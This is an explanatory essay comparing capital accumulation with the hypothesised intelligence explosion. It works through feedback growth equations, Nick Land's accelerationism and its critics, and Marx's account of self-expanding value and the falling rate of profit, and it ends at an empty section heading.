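# Capital accumulation as a runaway feedback and the intelligence explosion

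## What makes growth run away instead of levelling off?

Capital accumulation is the process by which an economy reinvests part of its output to add to its machines, buildings and other produced means of production. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help make better AI systems, which then help more, and this feedback is strong enough to accelerate AI progress without any growth in outside inputs. Economists have studied accumulation since Adam Smith and David Ricardo. The idea of an intelligence explosion dates from 1965, when the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual tasks could design an even better machine.

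Some writers see capital accumulation and the intelligence explosion as a single process. The British philosopher Nick Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, describes industrial capitalism as a circuit that already amplifies itself, with AI among the technologies that now intensify it. Others use long-run economic statistics or models of AI research to argue that growth could become explosive. All of them rely on feedback, in which the result of a change acts back on its cause. Growth may speed up, hold steady or fade depending on how strong the feedback is, so feedback alone does not make growth run away. A short equation shows why.

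### Stocks, flows and capital

A stock is a quantity at a given moment, such as the water in a bath. A flow is a quantity per unit of time, such as the water running in from the tap or out through the drain. Capital is a stock of machines, buildings, computer chips and other produced things that people use to produce other things. Investment is the flow into that stock, and depreciation is the flow out of it as equipment wears out or becomes obsolete.

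Roughly three-quarters of private investment in the United States in 2025 replaced capital that the economy was using up, and the rest added a little under 2% to the capital stock. Private fixed assets stood at $70.3 trillion at the end of 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Changes in Net Stock of Produced Assets*. Private investment over the following year was $5.46 trillion in the Federal Reserve's *Private Domestic Sectors; Gross Fixed Investment and Inventories, Transactions*, which also counts additions to inventories. Depreciation was between $4.1 trillion and $4.3 trillion a year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of fixed capital*.

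Capital affects its own growth in two opposite ways. More capital yields more output, and the economy can reinvest part of that output in still more capital. But a larger stock also loses more to wear each year, as David Roodman (2020) points out in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a study of economic growth since 10,000 BCE.

### Positive and negative feedback

Depreciation is an example of negative feedback, which counteracts a change and so keeps a system near where it was. The textbook example is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when a room cools below the chosen temperature and off when it warms past it. Land uses the same example, along with the governor of a steam engine, which reduces the supply of steam as the engine speeds up.

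Positive feedback is a loop in which an increase in a quantity, whether desirable or not, causes a further increase in it. If someone holds a microphone close to its loudspeaker, the microphone picks up a faint sound, the amplifier makes it louder, the loudspeaker plays it back, and the microphone picks up the louder version. Within moments the loop produces a howl. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, notes that the volume climbs in steps. With the microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker, each step lasts about a tenth of a second, the time sound takes to cross the gap. Ord calls the duration of one pass around a loop the generation time.

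Even with a microphone, the loop may not howl. Suppose a steady source makes 1 unit of sound and each pass around the loop returns half of what went in. The returns are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and the total settles at 2 units, twice as loud as the source alone. If each pass returns nine-tenths, the total settles at 10 units. The sound would grow without limit only if each pass returned at least as much as went in, but in practice it stops at the loudest level the amplifier can produce.

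### The growth equation

The microphone loop multiplies a sound by a fixed factor. In an economy or a field of research, the strength of the loop may itself change as the quantity grows. The simplest equation that allows for this is

dX/dt = kX^p

Here X is whatever grows, such as a population, an economy's output or the capability of an AI system. The rate at which X increases at a given moment is dX/dt, k is a constant that scales this rate, and p is the growth exponent. If p is 0, X gains the same amount every year regardless of its size, so there is no feedback. Any p above 0 gives positive feedback, because a larger X gains more each year.

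Dividing both sides by X gives the percentage growth rate, kX^(p−1). If p is below 1, this rate falls as X grows. If p is exactly 1, it stays constant, which is exponential growth. If p is above 1, it rises with X.

For example, suppose X starts at 1 and k is 0.01 per year, so that growth begins at 1% a year whatever the exponent.

| Exponent p | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling | What happens later |
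|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83 years | 117 years | 166 years | X keeps rising, but its percentage growth fades towards zero |
| 1 | 69 years | 69 years | 69 years | Growth stays at 1% a year |
| 2 | 50 years | 25 years | 12.5 years | The formula reaches infinity at year 100 |

At p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The doublings take 50, 25, 12.5 years and so on, which sum to 100 years, so X passes every finite level before year 100. The equation's solution, X = 1/(1 − t/100), gives the same result because its denominator falls to zero at t = 100. The equation produces this kind of growth, called hyperbolic growth, whenever p exceeds 1. At p = 0.5, X still adds to its own growth, so the feedback is still positive, but growth does not run away because each doubling takes about 1.4 times as long as the last.

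The exponent p is what economists call an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that goes with a 1% change in another. A 1% rise in X raises the yearly addition to X by about 2% when p = 2 and by about 0.5% when p = 0.5.

Growth curves with p near the boundary are hard to tell apart at first. With p = 1.1 the first doubling takes 67 years, against 69 for exponential growth, and an observer with rough data could easily miss the difference. Yet the p = 1.1 curve reaches infinity in year 1,000, which exponential growth never does. Ord warns that this sensitivity to p is a practical problem for AI, where the available measures of capability are noisy.

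None of the three cases in the table levels off, because the equation has no outflow or ceiling. Suppose that X also loses 0.2% of itself every year, as capital does when it depreciates. At p = 0.5, the losses grow faster than the additions, and X levels off at 25, where the two are equal. At p = 1, the losses only cut growth from 1% to 0.8% a year. At p = 2, they delay the point at which X becomes infinite from year 100 to about year 112. Even a small rate of loss can therefore stop growth when the feedback is weak, which is one reason why diminishing returns, meaning that each further unit of an input adds less output than the last, matter so much to arguments about capital.

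A strong loop can also fail to start. With p = 2 and the same losses, an X that began below 0.2 would lose more than it gained and shrink towards zero. Roodman found a similar pattern in economic models where every input, including technology, raises output and grows through reinvestment. The inputs in those models either reach infinity at a finite date or decay towards zero, and under broadly plausible assumptions they usually reach infinity.

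### What a singularity in a formula means

A singularity is the finite date at which a growth formula reaches infinity. In this sense the word means only that the curve has a vertical asymptote, though futurists have also applied it to various turning points in the history of technology. Growth can keep accelerating without having a singularity. Some superexponential growth, for example, has a percentage rate that never stops rising but doesn't reach infinity at any finite date.

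In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and colleagues made the best-known prediction of a singularity in social science. They fitted a curve to world population since the birth of Jesus, extended it, and announced, apparently tongue in cheek, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman, who retells the story, notes that the growth rate of world population peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The economist Robert Solow, whose own influential growth model settles into steady growth, joked about the difference between saying that a quantity will eventually pass every limit and promising that it will do so "before Christmas".

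A formula shouldn't be discarded just because it reaches infinity at a finite date, since it may describe a great deal before it stops matching reality. Ord doubts that anyone who works on intelligence explosions expects a real quantity to become infinite. The usual belief is that the model will fail before then. In the example with p = 2, X takes 90 years to grow from 1 to 10, nine more years to reach 100, and less than one more to reach 1,000. If the formula broke down in year 99, it would still have described a hundredfold increase correctly, and better than an exponential could. Something that the model leaves out must take over by the date of the singularity at the latest.

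The formula does not show what takes over from hyperbolic growth. One possibility is that growth reaches a ceiling. Many processes that look exponential at first follow an S-shaped curve, because a limiting effect such as overcrowding starts small and comes to dominate, and Ord expects that hyperbolic growth could end in the same way. Another possibility is that delays limit growth. The equation assumes that every gain feeds back instantly, but people need time to adopt an innovation. Roodman observes that a model with a fixed delay produces only "really big numbers" rather than infinity. When he added natural resources that production uses up, the simulated economy took off, exhausted its resources and collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the long-run path is unstable, and therefore considers a wide range of futures worth examining, including bad ones.

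An infinite value also doesn't always represent something extraordinary. Ord gives the example of measuring an AI system's reliability by the average time between its failures. If the system stops making mistakes on a certain set of tasks, that average becomes infinite, while the share of those tasks it completes correctly rises to 100%, which is impressive but ordinary. The singularity results from the choice of measure, and the system could still be poor at all other tasks.

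### Four accounts of what feeds back

Applying the equation to history or to AI requires deciding what X is and what it acts on. Economists usually distinguish capital from technology, meaning know-how, such as how to make a phone rather than the phone itself. The distinction matters for feedback because one firm's use of a machine keeps others from using it, while any number of firms can use the same idea at once. The standard measure of technology's contribution is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of capital and labour used do not explain. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of output by an index of combined labour and capital. BLS (2026) reported that it rose by 0.8% in the private business sector in 2025, while output rose by 2.6% and combined inputs by 1.7%. Because the figure is a remainder, it also includes measurement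 errors and anything else that the two inputs miss.

Four accounts of runaway growth describe the feedback loop differently. In Land's capital-feedback account, commerce and industry "mutually excite each other in a runaway process" that becomes more autonomous as it intensifies. In the hyperbolic-growth account, a larger human economy produces more new ideas, which enlarge it further, so the growth rate rises with the economy's size. The economist Michael Kremer applied this account to population in 1993, and Roodman tests it against estimates of world output. The economist Robin Hanson's growth-mode account divides history into long periods of roughly steady exponential growth, such as the farming and industrial eras, with relatively abrupt shifts to a faster rate between them. In the intelligence-explosion account, which goes back to Good, AI systems do the research that produces better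 AI systems, so AI progress accelerates.

The accounts disagree about what feeds back into what, and how strongly. Hyperbolic growth requires an exponent above 1 for the whole economy over thousands of years. Growth modes require an exponent close to 1 within each era and a separate cause for the shifts between eras. An intelligence explosion could begin with a strong loop inside AI research even while the rest of the economy grew at its usual few per cent a year. Land's essay describes a circuit that feeds its own growth but doesn't quantify the strength of the feedback. That description would fit an exponent of 0.5 as well as an exponent of 2, although only the exponent of 2 would produce runaway growth.

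## Who says capitalism is already a self-improving loop, and what do they claim?

Nick Land is the writer most closely associated with the idea that capitalism already improves itself and will produce machine intelligence. He taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, later moved to Shanghai, and became a leading figure of the neo-reactionary right, which rejects democracy. Vincent Lê's *The no-human future* (2026) traces these changes of position to one motive, Land's wish to show that reality does not revolve around human beings.

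The position is called accelerationism. The critic Benjamin Noys coined the word in 2010, and Nick Land took the slogan "accelerate the process" from a 1972 book by the French theorists Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. Land sets out the thesis in three short texts from 2014 and 2017, none of which contains data.

### The thesis in Land's own texts

In March 2014 Land told a conference that a single question had guided him for twenty years, "the teleological identity of capitalism and artificial intelligence", meaning that the two are heading for the same end even if they look different now. Land (2014), in *The Teleological Identity of Capitalism and Artificial Intelligence*, supports the idea by comparing two debates. In AI, some people had turned from building intelligent machines to asking what safeguards could protect the public from them. In political economy, people have long argued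 over how far markets should run without control. Both debates draw on ideas of self-organisation and spontaneous order, which writers such as Kevin Kelly had applied to both markets and computing.

The resemblance is real, but it is between how people discuss capitalism and how they discuss AI. Biologists also use ideas of self-organisation, and nobody infers that ecosystems and stock markets are heading toward the same outcome. Land ended by asking the audience whether capitalism and AI could usefully be separated. *Akseleracijos ekstazė* (Linartas Tuomas, 2022), a Lithuanian study of Land's concept of capital, quotes a later interview, from 2017, in which he says more directly that capitalism and AI are the same process.

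In the second text, *Teleoplexy* (Urbanomic), Land defines acceleration as the time-structure of capital accumulation. The definition draws on the Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, who described production with capital as roundabout. Someone who spends a week weaving a fishing net catches nothing that week but catches more every week afterward. The net takes both saving, since the weaver goes without fish, and technology, since the weaver must know how to make it. Land concludes that technology and economics are barely distinguishable under modern capitalism, and he uses the word "techonomic" for the combined process, in which commerce pays for better machinery that in turn expands commerce.

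Land coined "teleoplexy", from the Greek *telos* (an end or purpose), to name a reversal of means and ends. People first make tools to serve their own purposes, but as capitalism develops, Land argues, improving the tools becomes the purpose of the whole process. This idea has a precedent in Karl Marx's account of value that expands itself. Land also uses "teleoplexy" for a quantity that comes in degrees, like temperature, and that he calls "indistinguishable from intelligence".

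Land also sketches how the process might end. Prices already steer investment. If they came to favour whatever speeds up technology most, capital would flow into automation and self-improving machines, and the price system would become a kind of thinking that enhances itself. Land calls this outcome Techonomic Singularity, an escape into intelligence explosion.

The 2017 essay, which describes a circuit in which commerce and industry excite each other, is the bluntest of the three about people. Land writes that the circuit "grows in order to grow" and that mankind is its "temporary host, not its master".

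### Five claims in one

Land presents all this as a single thesis, but it contains five claims, and a reader could accept some of them and reject the others:

1. There is a loop in which commerce and industry enlarge each other.
2. The loop amplifies on balance, despite everything that holds it back.
3. It runs independently of human purposes.
4. What it increases is intelligence.
5. It ends in machine intelligence.

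The claim that the loop exists is empirical and the easiest to accept. Firms sell goods, buy equipment with the proceeds and then sell more. In the United States, investment still exceeds depreciation.

Whether the loop amplifies on balance is also an empirical question, though Land treats it largely as a logical one. In *Teleoplexy* he says that acceleration is the normal behaviour of any cumulative circuit stimulated by its own output, and that all feedback processes are either explosions or traps. He is right that such a circuit can add more every year, but its percentage growth still declines if the growth exponent is below 1. Only measurement can show whether an economy's exponent is high enough for an explosion.

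Land accepts that accelerationists must eventually measure teleoplexy, but he gives several reasons why this is hard. Prices give only relative values. Asset prices also include guesses about the future that may prove wrong. The market that sets the values is itself part of what must be valued. Official statistics may miss productive equipment in people's homes, such as computers and 3D printers, because statisticians can class it as consumer goods. These are fair points about price data, but they also weaken Land's case, because no one can have measured a rise in teleoplexy if no one can yet measure it.

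The claim that the loop is independent of human purposes is only partly empirical. If governments or voters tried to turn output to other uses, the loop might continue or slow down, and past attempts offer some evidence. The claim that the loop's only purpose is itself is harder to test, because a loop has no intentions to examine. Oscar Tyler, in *The Future Takes Care of Itself*, explains that Land relies on teleonomy, meaning behaviour that looks goal-directed but requires no conscious intention. Tyler objects that Land then goes further and makes capital an agent, so that labour, law and colonial violence become less prominent in his history. This objection counts against treating capital as an agent, but not against the more modest claim that competition may force firms to reinvest regardless of what their owners would prefer.

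The claim that the loop increases intelligence depends on what "intelligence" means. Land links teleoplexy to complexity, connectivity, efficiency and "operational capability". If intelligence just means efficiency, the claim adds little to saying that the loop amplifies. The claim is more substantial if intelligence means the ability to solve many kinds of problem, but rising output is weak evidence for it, because a country can produce more steel every year without any system in it getting better at solving new problems. Whether an economy could count as a mind is a separate and partly philosophical question.

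Land's claim about how the process ends is an empirical prediction. According to Tuomas, Land expected in the mid-1990s that artificial intelligence would overtake biological intelligence within a few decades. If this came true, it would not by itself support the rest of his thesis, because I. J. Good predicted the same without any theory of capitalism. Support for Land's account in particular would require evidence that markets and investment, and not some other cause, had driven AI to that point. The process might also fail before then. Tuomas criticises Land for neglecting the threat of a climate crisis, and Land allows that powerful institutions could abort the singularity, "perhaps in the name of a 'friendly AI'".

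### Capital as whatever accelerates

A claim in Land's 2017 essay makes the thesis harder to test than this list suggests. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams published a manifesto for a left-wing accelerationism, which would keep technological acceleration and discard capitalism. Land dismisses the project, writing that anything that can consistently feed social and historical acceleration "will necessarily, or by essence, be capital", so no clearly left-wing version can gain serious momentum.

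This step means that no economy could refute the thesis. If a state without private firms or markets built self-improving AI and its economy took off, then by Land's criterion whatever drove the take-off would be capital, and the case would support his thesis. If a free-market economy stagnated for a century, Land could blame the "retardations, partial compensations, or inhibitions" that he sets apart from capitalism proper.

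The argument also shifts between two meanings of "capital". Srnicek and Williams oppose capitalism in something like the usual sense, an economy of private owners and markets, while Land's premise defines capital as whatever accelerates. If a public programme of the kind they wanted did speed up technology, it would count as capital in Land's sense and still be what they had asked for. An essay in Triple Ampersand (2025) criticises Land more broadly along these lines, arguing that a philosophical view has to answer objections and revise itself "rather than laundering its commitments into destiny".

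The best reply on Land's behalf is that the sentence only defines capital, and that his empirical claims are separate. Chemists define a catalyst as a substance that speeds up a reaction and comes out of it unchanged. Every catalyst therefore speeds up its reaction by definition, but it takes an experiment to find out whether platinum catalyses a particular reaction. Similarly, Land's definition of capital does not settle whether the loop amplifies or where it leads. *Teleoplexy* supports this reading, because Land writes there that accelerationism has a real object only if the process it describes exists, and that research might "confirm or disconfirm" the expected singularity.

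The reply saves the thesis but weakens Land's case against a left-wing acceleration. If the sentence is a definition, it cannot rule one out, and Land needs evidence about planned and market economies that the essay does not provide. Testing the thesis also requires saying in advance which institutions count as capital, and keeping to that list when the results come in.

### Andreessen's machine that serves people

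The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen brought a friendlier version to a much larger audience in October 2023 with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. Fortune (2023) quoted his belief that the "techno-capital machine of markets and innovation" never ends and "spirals continuously upward". *Superhuman Fantasies*, an essay on Nietzsche and the techno-optimists, traces the concept to Land. Andreessen lists Land as a "patron saint" of his thinking, as Monica Sobchak notes in *In conversation with Nick Land, the ‘father of accelerationism’*.

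Andreessen gives more of a mechanism than Land does. In a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, he argues that producers specialise and trade, prices fall, and buyers spend the money they save on new goods, which entrepreneurs keep inventing because human wants are endless. This explains why people buy the extra output, but not why growth should speed up. The same cycle could occur in an economy growing at a constant 2% a year, or in one whose growth was slowing.

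Andreessen's bigger disagreement with Land is over whose purposes the machine serves. He accepts that it is a self-amplifying loop but rejects its independence, writing that it "works for us" and may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Another Fortune article (2023) quoted his hope for an "intelligence takeoff" that would expand human capabilities.

He also wants people to keep the machine going. The Genetic Literacy Project quotes his definition of accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development", which is meant to ensure that the spiral continues forever. This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the spiral never ends, because a spiral that needs deliberate propulsion could stop. Whether it amplifies on balance would then depend on what people choose to do.

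### Shalizi's singularity in the past

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2010) argues in *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, a short blog post that he introduces as a "semi-crank pet notion", that the Singularity has already happened. He identifies it with the industrial revolution, or the long nineteenth century, and says it was over by the close of 1918. He uses the word for a historical upheaval and gives no growth formula.

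Shalizi finds in that period every feature that futurists expect of the Singularity. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, society changed beyond recognition, and old limits of space and time fell away. Markets and bureaucracies emerged as vast, inhuman systems of information-processing and control. He attributes to them an implacable "drive" to expand, avoiding the word "purpose" because it sounds too human. But he describes them as "not even intelligent, as we experience intelligence".

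Shalizi therefore agrees with Land that the process escapes human purposes, but he doesn't think intelligence is what it increases. He also counts public bureaucracies among the expanding systems, whereas Land usually treats government as a brake. His checklist shows that the industrial era fits a common description of the Singularity, but that description is loose enough that it could fit more than one period. It also doesn't rule out a second upheaval or fix an end date. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who takes up Shalizi's argument, divides the change into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and a stage from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns for the future.

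### Lê's universal capitalism

Vincent Lê, who wrote a 2025 book on Land, also argued in a 2023 interview that the technological singularity has already happened. Lê recalls the interview in *Capitalism as Singularity*. Unlike Shalizi, Lê sees intelligence in the process and describes capitalism as a possible "superintelligence in the making".

In *A Conversation with Nick Land (Part 2)*, Lê defines capitalism by two features. The first is a reversal of means and ends. Competition compels producers to put most of their profits into better means of production, which earn profits that they must reinvest. The second is competitive selection, in which rival technologies compete in the market, and costs and profits show which are real improvements. Lê argues that capitalism in this sense is a condition of all goal-directed intelligence. This resembles the AI safety thesis of instrumental convergence,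 that agents with almost any goal will pursue some of the same subgoals, such as acquiring resources. Lê acknowledges that the usual versions of that thesis do not include competition as the best way to pursue those subgoals.

By appealing to competition, Lê explains more clearly than Land why the loop might run regardless of what its participants want. Lê's claim that every goal-directed agent is capitalist to some degree is less useful, because it cannot explain why industrial growth began when and where it did. Lê partly concedes this by treating modern capitalism, since roughly the seventeenth century, as the fullest expression of a tendency that is always present.

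In the same conversation Land agrees with much of this but objects to Lê's confidence. He calls capitalism an "anomalous breakout phenomenon" that human societies usually contain, and says that anyone certain it must win is "in some sense deluded". His main example is China, which he thinks was extremely good at preventing capitalism until a century of foreign humiliation broke its defences. His example of a breakout is northern Italy, where the city-states could not agree on a common policy. Technicians and military engineers could therefore take their inventions from one state to another, and any state that refused them risked falling behind its rivals.

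On this account, the loop escapes human control only while rival powers fail to coordinate. This is a weaker claim than the 2017 essay makes, and easier to check against history. Lê replies that politics can change the speed of the process but not where it leads. Land largely accepts this, and compares the remaining puzzle to the Calvinist problem of how people can act freely if God has already settled the future. But Lê's version is harder to test than Land's objection. If a society contained capitalism for a thousand years, that would count against the claim that the loop runs independently of politics, but Lê could still call it a very long delay.

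## What did Marx mean by value that expands itself?

In 1867, Karl Marx described capital as value that expands itself. A century and a half later, Land wrote of a circuit that grows in order to grow. The descriptions sound alike, but Marx thought the expansion depended on people working for wages.

An economist would call any working loom capital, but Marx calls it capital only while its owner uses it to turn a sum of money into a larger sum. Capital in Marx's sense is value in motion, which takes the form of money, machinery, hired labour or unsold cloth at different stages.

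### Buying in order to sell

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx distinguishes two ways of using money. A peasant sells corn for £3 and spends the £3 on clothes. Marx writes this as C–M–C, for commodity, money, commodity. The sequence ends when the peasant has the clothes. A merchant begins with money, buys £100 of cotton and sells it for £110. Marx writes this as M–C–M′, where M′ is the original sum plus an increment that he calls surplus value.

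The merchant's circuit has no natural end. The £110 differs from the £100 only in amount, so any reason the merchant had to increase the £100 also applies to the £110. If he spends the money on himself or locks it away, it stops being capital. Marx cites Aristotle, who contrasted household management, which needs only a limited quantity of useful things, with moneymaking, which has no limit.

The formula M–C–M′ gives a motive for continuing but doesn't specify how the gain from each round scales with the capital invested. It fits both a merchant who earns 10% every round and one who earns £10 every round.

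For Marx, the aim of expanding value is built into the circuit of capital, and a person acts as a capitalist, or "capital personified", only so far as the pursuit of ever more wealth is his sole motive. This is partly true by definition, since an owner who stopped reinvesting would no longer count as a capitalist. Whether real owners have to behave this way depends on what competition does to those who don't.

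### The automatic subject

Marx writes that value becomes an "automatic subject" as it changes from money into goods and back. The phrase translates his German literally, and Moishe Postone (2003) quotes it from a modern translation in *Lukács and the Dialectical Critique of Capitalism*. The older English version has only "an automatically active character". A subject here is something that acts, rather than something acted on. "Automatic" may mislead a modern reader because, as Micaloni (2018) points out in *Dall'anima semovente al 'soggetto automatico'*, an automaton can mean something that has the source of its movement within itself.

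Marx is partly mocking in this passage. He credits value with an "occult quality" of adding to itself and says it "lays golden eggs". He also says the formula describes only how capital appears in buying and selling, and these exchanges cannot explain where the extra £10 comes from. If everyone trades goods at their full value, nobody gains. If the merchant sells cotton for more than it is worth, the buyer loses what the merchant gains, and the total stays the same.

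### Why the expansion needs living labour

Marx argues that the increment comes from production. An employer pays a wage for labour-power, which is a worker's capacity to work. Marx measures a good's value by the labour time normally needed to make it. Suppose a worker's daily wage buys goods that take four hours to make, and the worker works for eight. The employer pays the equivalent of four hours' labour and sells the product of eight, and the four-hour difference is surplus value. In *Capital Volume II*, Marx therefore expands the circuit to M–C … P … C′–M′, where P is production and C′ is the goods produced, which are worth more than the inputs.

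In this theory, machines and materials pass on only the value they already contain. If a loom took 1,000 hours to build and wears out after 10,000 yards of cloth, it adds a tenth of an hour to the value of each yard, however much it speeds up the weaver. Marx calls spending on machines and materials constant capital, c, because its value doesn't change in production. He calls spending on wages variable capital, v, because the labour it buys adds more value than it costs. The excess is surplus value, s.

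A firm that uses better technology to double its output per hour before its rivals do can undercut them and still earn extra profit. Once every firm has caught up, an hour of weaving yields twice as much cloth but the same value as before. Postone, in *Rethinking Marx's Critical Theory*, calls this a treadmill. Material wealth, his term for useful goods, can multiply quickly while value doesn't.

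### Marx's growth model

Marx worked out how a whole economy could expand in the second volume of *Capital*, which Friedrich Engels edited after his death. *Capital Volume II* states the loop in plain terms: increased capital furnishes an increased product in the next cycle. The numerical example divides the economy into department I, which makes means of production such as machines and materials, and department II, which makes consumer goods. They begin with:

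- Department I: 4,000c + 1,000v + 1,000s = 6,000
- Department II: 1,500c + 750v + 750s = 3,000

The owners in department I consume half of their surplus and reinvest the other 500. They divide it in the same proportions as their existing capital, with 400 going on means of production and 100 on wages. Their capital rises by 10%, from 5,000 to 5,500. Since all the ratios stay the same, it rises by another 10% in each later year.

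Department II has to adjust. Department I makes 6,000 of means of production and now uses 4,400 of them itself, which leaves 1,600. Department II can therefore raise its constant capital only from 1,500 to 1,600, or by 6.7%, and it increases wages in proportion. From then on the amount left over for it grows by 10% a year, and so does the department. The outputs in *Capital Volume II* are:

| Year | Department I | Department II | Total | Growth |
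|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 | – |
| 2 | 6,600 | 3,200 | 9,800 | 8.9% |
| 3 | 7,260 | 3,520 | 10,780 | 10.0% |
| 4 | 7,986 | 3,872 | 11,858 | 10.0% |
| 5 | 8,784 | 4,259 | 13,043 | 10.0% |
| 6 | 9,662 | 4,686 | 14,348 | 10.0% |

Marx's totals are correct apart from rounding. After the first year's adjustment, the economy grows exponentially, with an exponent of exactly 1, and doubles about every seven years. The growth is not hyperbolic, because nothing in the example makes a larger economy more productive than a smaller one. The 10% growth rate follows from Marx's chosen assumptions that capital in department I returns 20% and that capitalists there reinvest half of that return. According to Fox (1985), in *Understanding Capital Volume II*, the example is mainly meant to show that a whole economy can expand in this way at all.

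The example also needs a growing workforce. Total wages rise from 1,750 to 2,782 in five years, so if pay and hours stay the same, the number of workers has to grow by 59%. If the workforce stayed at its original size, its labour would create 3,500 of new value each year, and owners could add no more than that to their capital annually, even if they paid no wages. Growth by a fixed amount a year corresponds to an exponent of 0. So in Marx's units, self-expansion can't run away unless the number of hours worked does too.

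### Machines that make machines

Marx saw a technological loop in industry. In the chapter on machinery in the first volume of *Capital*, he argues that large-scale industry could become self-supporting only once it used machines to build machines. Until then, the strength and skill of individual craftsmen limited the size, number and precision of the machines that factories could use.

That loop multiplies goods, but it raises surplus value only indirectly, by making what workers buy cheaper. Suppose a worker takes four hours of an eight-hour day to produce the value of his wage. If productivity doubles and his standard of living stays the same, two hours cover the wage and the employer gets six. Two further doublings give the employer seven hours and then seven and a half. The returns diminish sharply, since each doubling adds half as much surplus as the one before, and no amount of progress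 can push the surplus past the eight hours in the working day.

Marx took the idea of automated industry furthest in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he never published. Martin Spence, in *Marx against Marx*, dates the relevant passage to February 1858 and traces its usual title, the "Fragment on Machines", to an Italian translator in the 1960s. Marx imagines an "automatic system of machinery" driven by a self-moving power, with workers only as its "conscious linkages". Later in the notebooks, the human being becomes a "watchman and regulator" who stands beside production.

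Marx's automaton doesn't improve itself, so the passage anticipates Land less than it might seem to. The automaton's power comes from the accumulated knowledge of society, which Marx calls, in English, the "general intellect". *On the origins of Marx's general intellect*, by Matteo Pasquinelli, connects the phrase with the British campaign for popular education in the 1820s. Marx draws the political conclusion that once direct labour is no longer the great source of wealth, labour time must stop being the measure of wealth, and exchange value must lose its role too.

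Marx thought capitalism was heading towards this point against the interests of capitalists. Each firm gains an advantage by replacing workers with machines, but workers are the source of the surplus that all firms depend on. Nesbitt, in *From the Moving Contradiction to the Automatic Subject*, describes this "moving contradiction" as the starting point of Postone's interpretation. Marques (2022), in *Intelecto geral*, regards Marx's treatment of the general intellect as a misconception. Postone doesn't expect automation to end capitalism by itself. He argues that the system makes much labour unnecessary for producing goods but keeps re-creating the need for it, because people still have to work to obtain what others produce.

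### The falling rate of profit

The same dependence on labour led Marx to expect the rate of profit to fall. He defines this rate as s/(c + v), the surplus divided by all the capital that produced it. Department I starts with a rate of 1,000/5,000, or 20%. If mechanisation raises c from 4,000 to 9,000 while v and s stay the same, the rate halves to 10%.

Employers can respond by extracting more surplus from each worker, but only up to a limit. The workers in this example create 2,000 of new value in total, so if c reached 20,000, the rate of profit couldn't exceed 10% even if they worked for nothing.

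A lower rate of profit means slower accumulation. In Marx's second illustration in *Capital Volume II*, department I has five units of constant capital for each unit of wages, up from four in the first. The owners again reinvest half of a surplus of 1,000, but their capital is now 6,000, so it grows by 8.3% instead of 10%. If the ratio of constant capital to wages keeps rising as the economy accumulates, and nothing offsets it, percentage growth keeps falling, so the exponent is below 1 and growth does not run away.

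Many things can offset the tendency of the rate of profit to fall. For example, industry may build more machines but use less labour to build each one, so their total value needn't rise. Bresser-Pereira (1986) notes in *Tendência declinante da taxa de lucro e progresso técnico* that technical progress can save capital as well as labour, so Marx's conclusion depends on which kind of progress prevails.

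In *Technical changes and the rate of profit*, the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio (1961) raised a deeper objection, asking why firms would adopt machinery that lowered their profits. Nakatani and Hagiwara (1997) explain in *Product Innovation and the Rate of Profit* that he thought Marx had ignored the requirement that a new method be profitable. Okishio proved that if real wages stay constant and firms adopt only methods that cut their costs, the competitive rate of profit cannot end up lower than before.

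An imaginary farm economy that produces only corn shows why. All quantities are in tonnes:

| Method | Seed | Wages | Harvest | Profit | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old: 30 workers paid 1 tonne each | 50 | 30 | 100 | 20 | 25% |
| New: 10 workers paid 1 tonne each | 65 | 10 | 100 | 25 | 33% |
| New: 10 workers paid 2.1 tonnes each | 65 | 21 | 100 | 14 | 16% |

The new method uses more seed and far less labour, as Marx expected, yet at the old wage it raises the rate of profit. It lowers the ceiling, the rate that farmers would earn if labour were free, from 100% to 54%. But the ceiling can't fall below the 25% that they earned at first. A method with a lower ceiling than that would use more than 80 tonnes of seed, and no farmer would choose it because its seed alone would cost more than the old method.

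Profit falls in the last row because the workers' pay has more than doubled. The theorem rules out technical change as the cause of a falling profit rate while the wage stays the same. Samuel Bowles, who gives a simple proof of the theorem, says that it doesn't disprove a tendency of the profit rate to fall. Okishio concluded that changes in the profit rate depend on class conflict.

Some Marxists reject the theorem's treatment of time. Freeman (1998), in *A general refutation of Okishio's theorem*, objects that Okishio's proof determines all prices simultaneously, as if inputs and outputs sold at the same moment. If farmers using the new method spend £75 on seed and wages (75 tonnes at £1 a tonne) and the price falls to 90p by harvest, they sell 100 tonnes for £90 and make 20%, less than the original 25%. Andrew Kliman, in *The Okishio Theorem*, likewise accepts the mathematics but denies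 that the usual economic conclusion follows from it.

The reply matters for firms, which have to repay money they borrowed before prices fell. It matters less to the growth of the whole economy, because the new method still leaves 25 tonnes of corn to plant or eat, compared with 20 under the old one, whatever the corn sells for.

Li, Gu and Liang tested Okishio's theorem on US nonfinancial corporations from 1947 to 2018. They found that a rising ratio of constant to variable capital went with higher profit rates in the long run, once they allowed for changes in real wages. This supports the theorem, although one country's history can't show what mechanisation would do everywhere. Neither the theorem nor the data gives reason to treat Marx's law as a dependable limit on growth.

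### A subject without a self

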